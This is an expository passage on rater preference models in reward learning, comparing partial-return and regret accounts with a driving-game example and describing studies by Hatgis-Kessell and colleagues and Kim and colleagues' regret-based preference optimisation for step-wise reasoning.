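One example is a driving game in which each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. A car five moves from the goal would earn 45 with perfect driving.

| Three moves | Reward so far | Best reward still achievable | Regret |
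|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the goal | −3 | 48 | 0 |
| Away from the goal, collecting a coin | −2 | 42 | 5 |

With a choice sharpness of 1, a rater who judges by partial return picks the coin 73% of the time, while one who judges by regret picks the car heading for the goal 99% of the time. If the rater uses regret and the developer assumes partial return, the fitted reward function will reward progress towards the goal for its own sake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which regret fitted people's choices better than partial return did and produced rewards closer to what people wanted.

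When luck matters, they also consider the change in expected return, which is the reward so far plus the value of the final situation, minus the value of the starting situation. A driver who makes the right decision but has bad luck has no regret, but their expected return falls.

These distinctions disappear when a labeller compares two complete answers to the same prompt. An answer's regret is the best answer's utility minus its own, and the best answer's utility cancels when the two regrets are compared. The distinctions matter for conversations, tool use and partial chains of reasoning, where the labeller may not see the end.

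Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring raters' choices closer to a given preference model, rather than change the model. In one experiment they showed people the calculated regret or partial return of each option. In another they trained people to follow one of the models, and in a third they changed only the question. Showing the numbers and training people both produced choices close to the intended model. Showing the numbers requires the developer to know the reward already, so it is only a proof of concept. Training is more practical, but in a follow-up, people who had to apply their training to a new task did not conform at all to one of the models, possibly because of fatigue. Changing the question helped significantly only for some models in some settings.

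This approach can make the reward fitted to one person's choices more accurate, but the lower bound for many users still applies, because it already assumes that everyone follows the model perfectly. If training also makes raters more consistent, κ rises and the bound gets worse.

Kim and colleagues apply regret to language models that reason in steps. They argue that people judge an incomplete solution by imagining how it will continue and what the model could have done instead. Their method, regret-based preference optimisation (RePO), starts from the same quantity as DPO, β · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], and subtracts a term for how far the policy that produced the text is expected to depart from the best policy in later steps. A promising first step therefore scores lower if the model that wrote it would probably continue badly. They report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and on datasets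 of human preferences.

Under the regret reading, a rater's values are harder to identify in one respect, because each choice also depends on the rater's forecast. Kim and colleagues note that a rater who imagines a bad continuation may reverse their preference. Someone who values a correct solution at 1 and gives the model a 40% chance of reaching it will judge an unfinished attempt the same way as someone who values it at 0.5 and gives the model an 80% chance. To separate values from forecasts, a developer would have to ask raters what they expect or have them judge the finished work.
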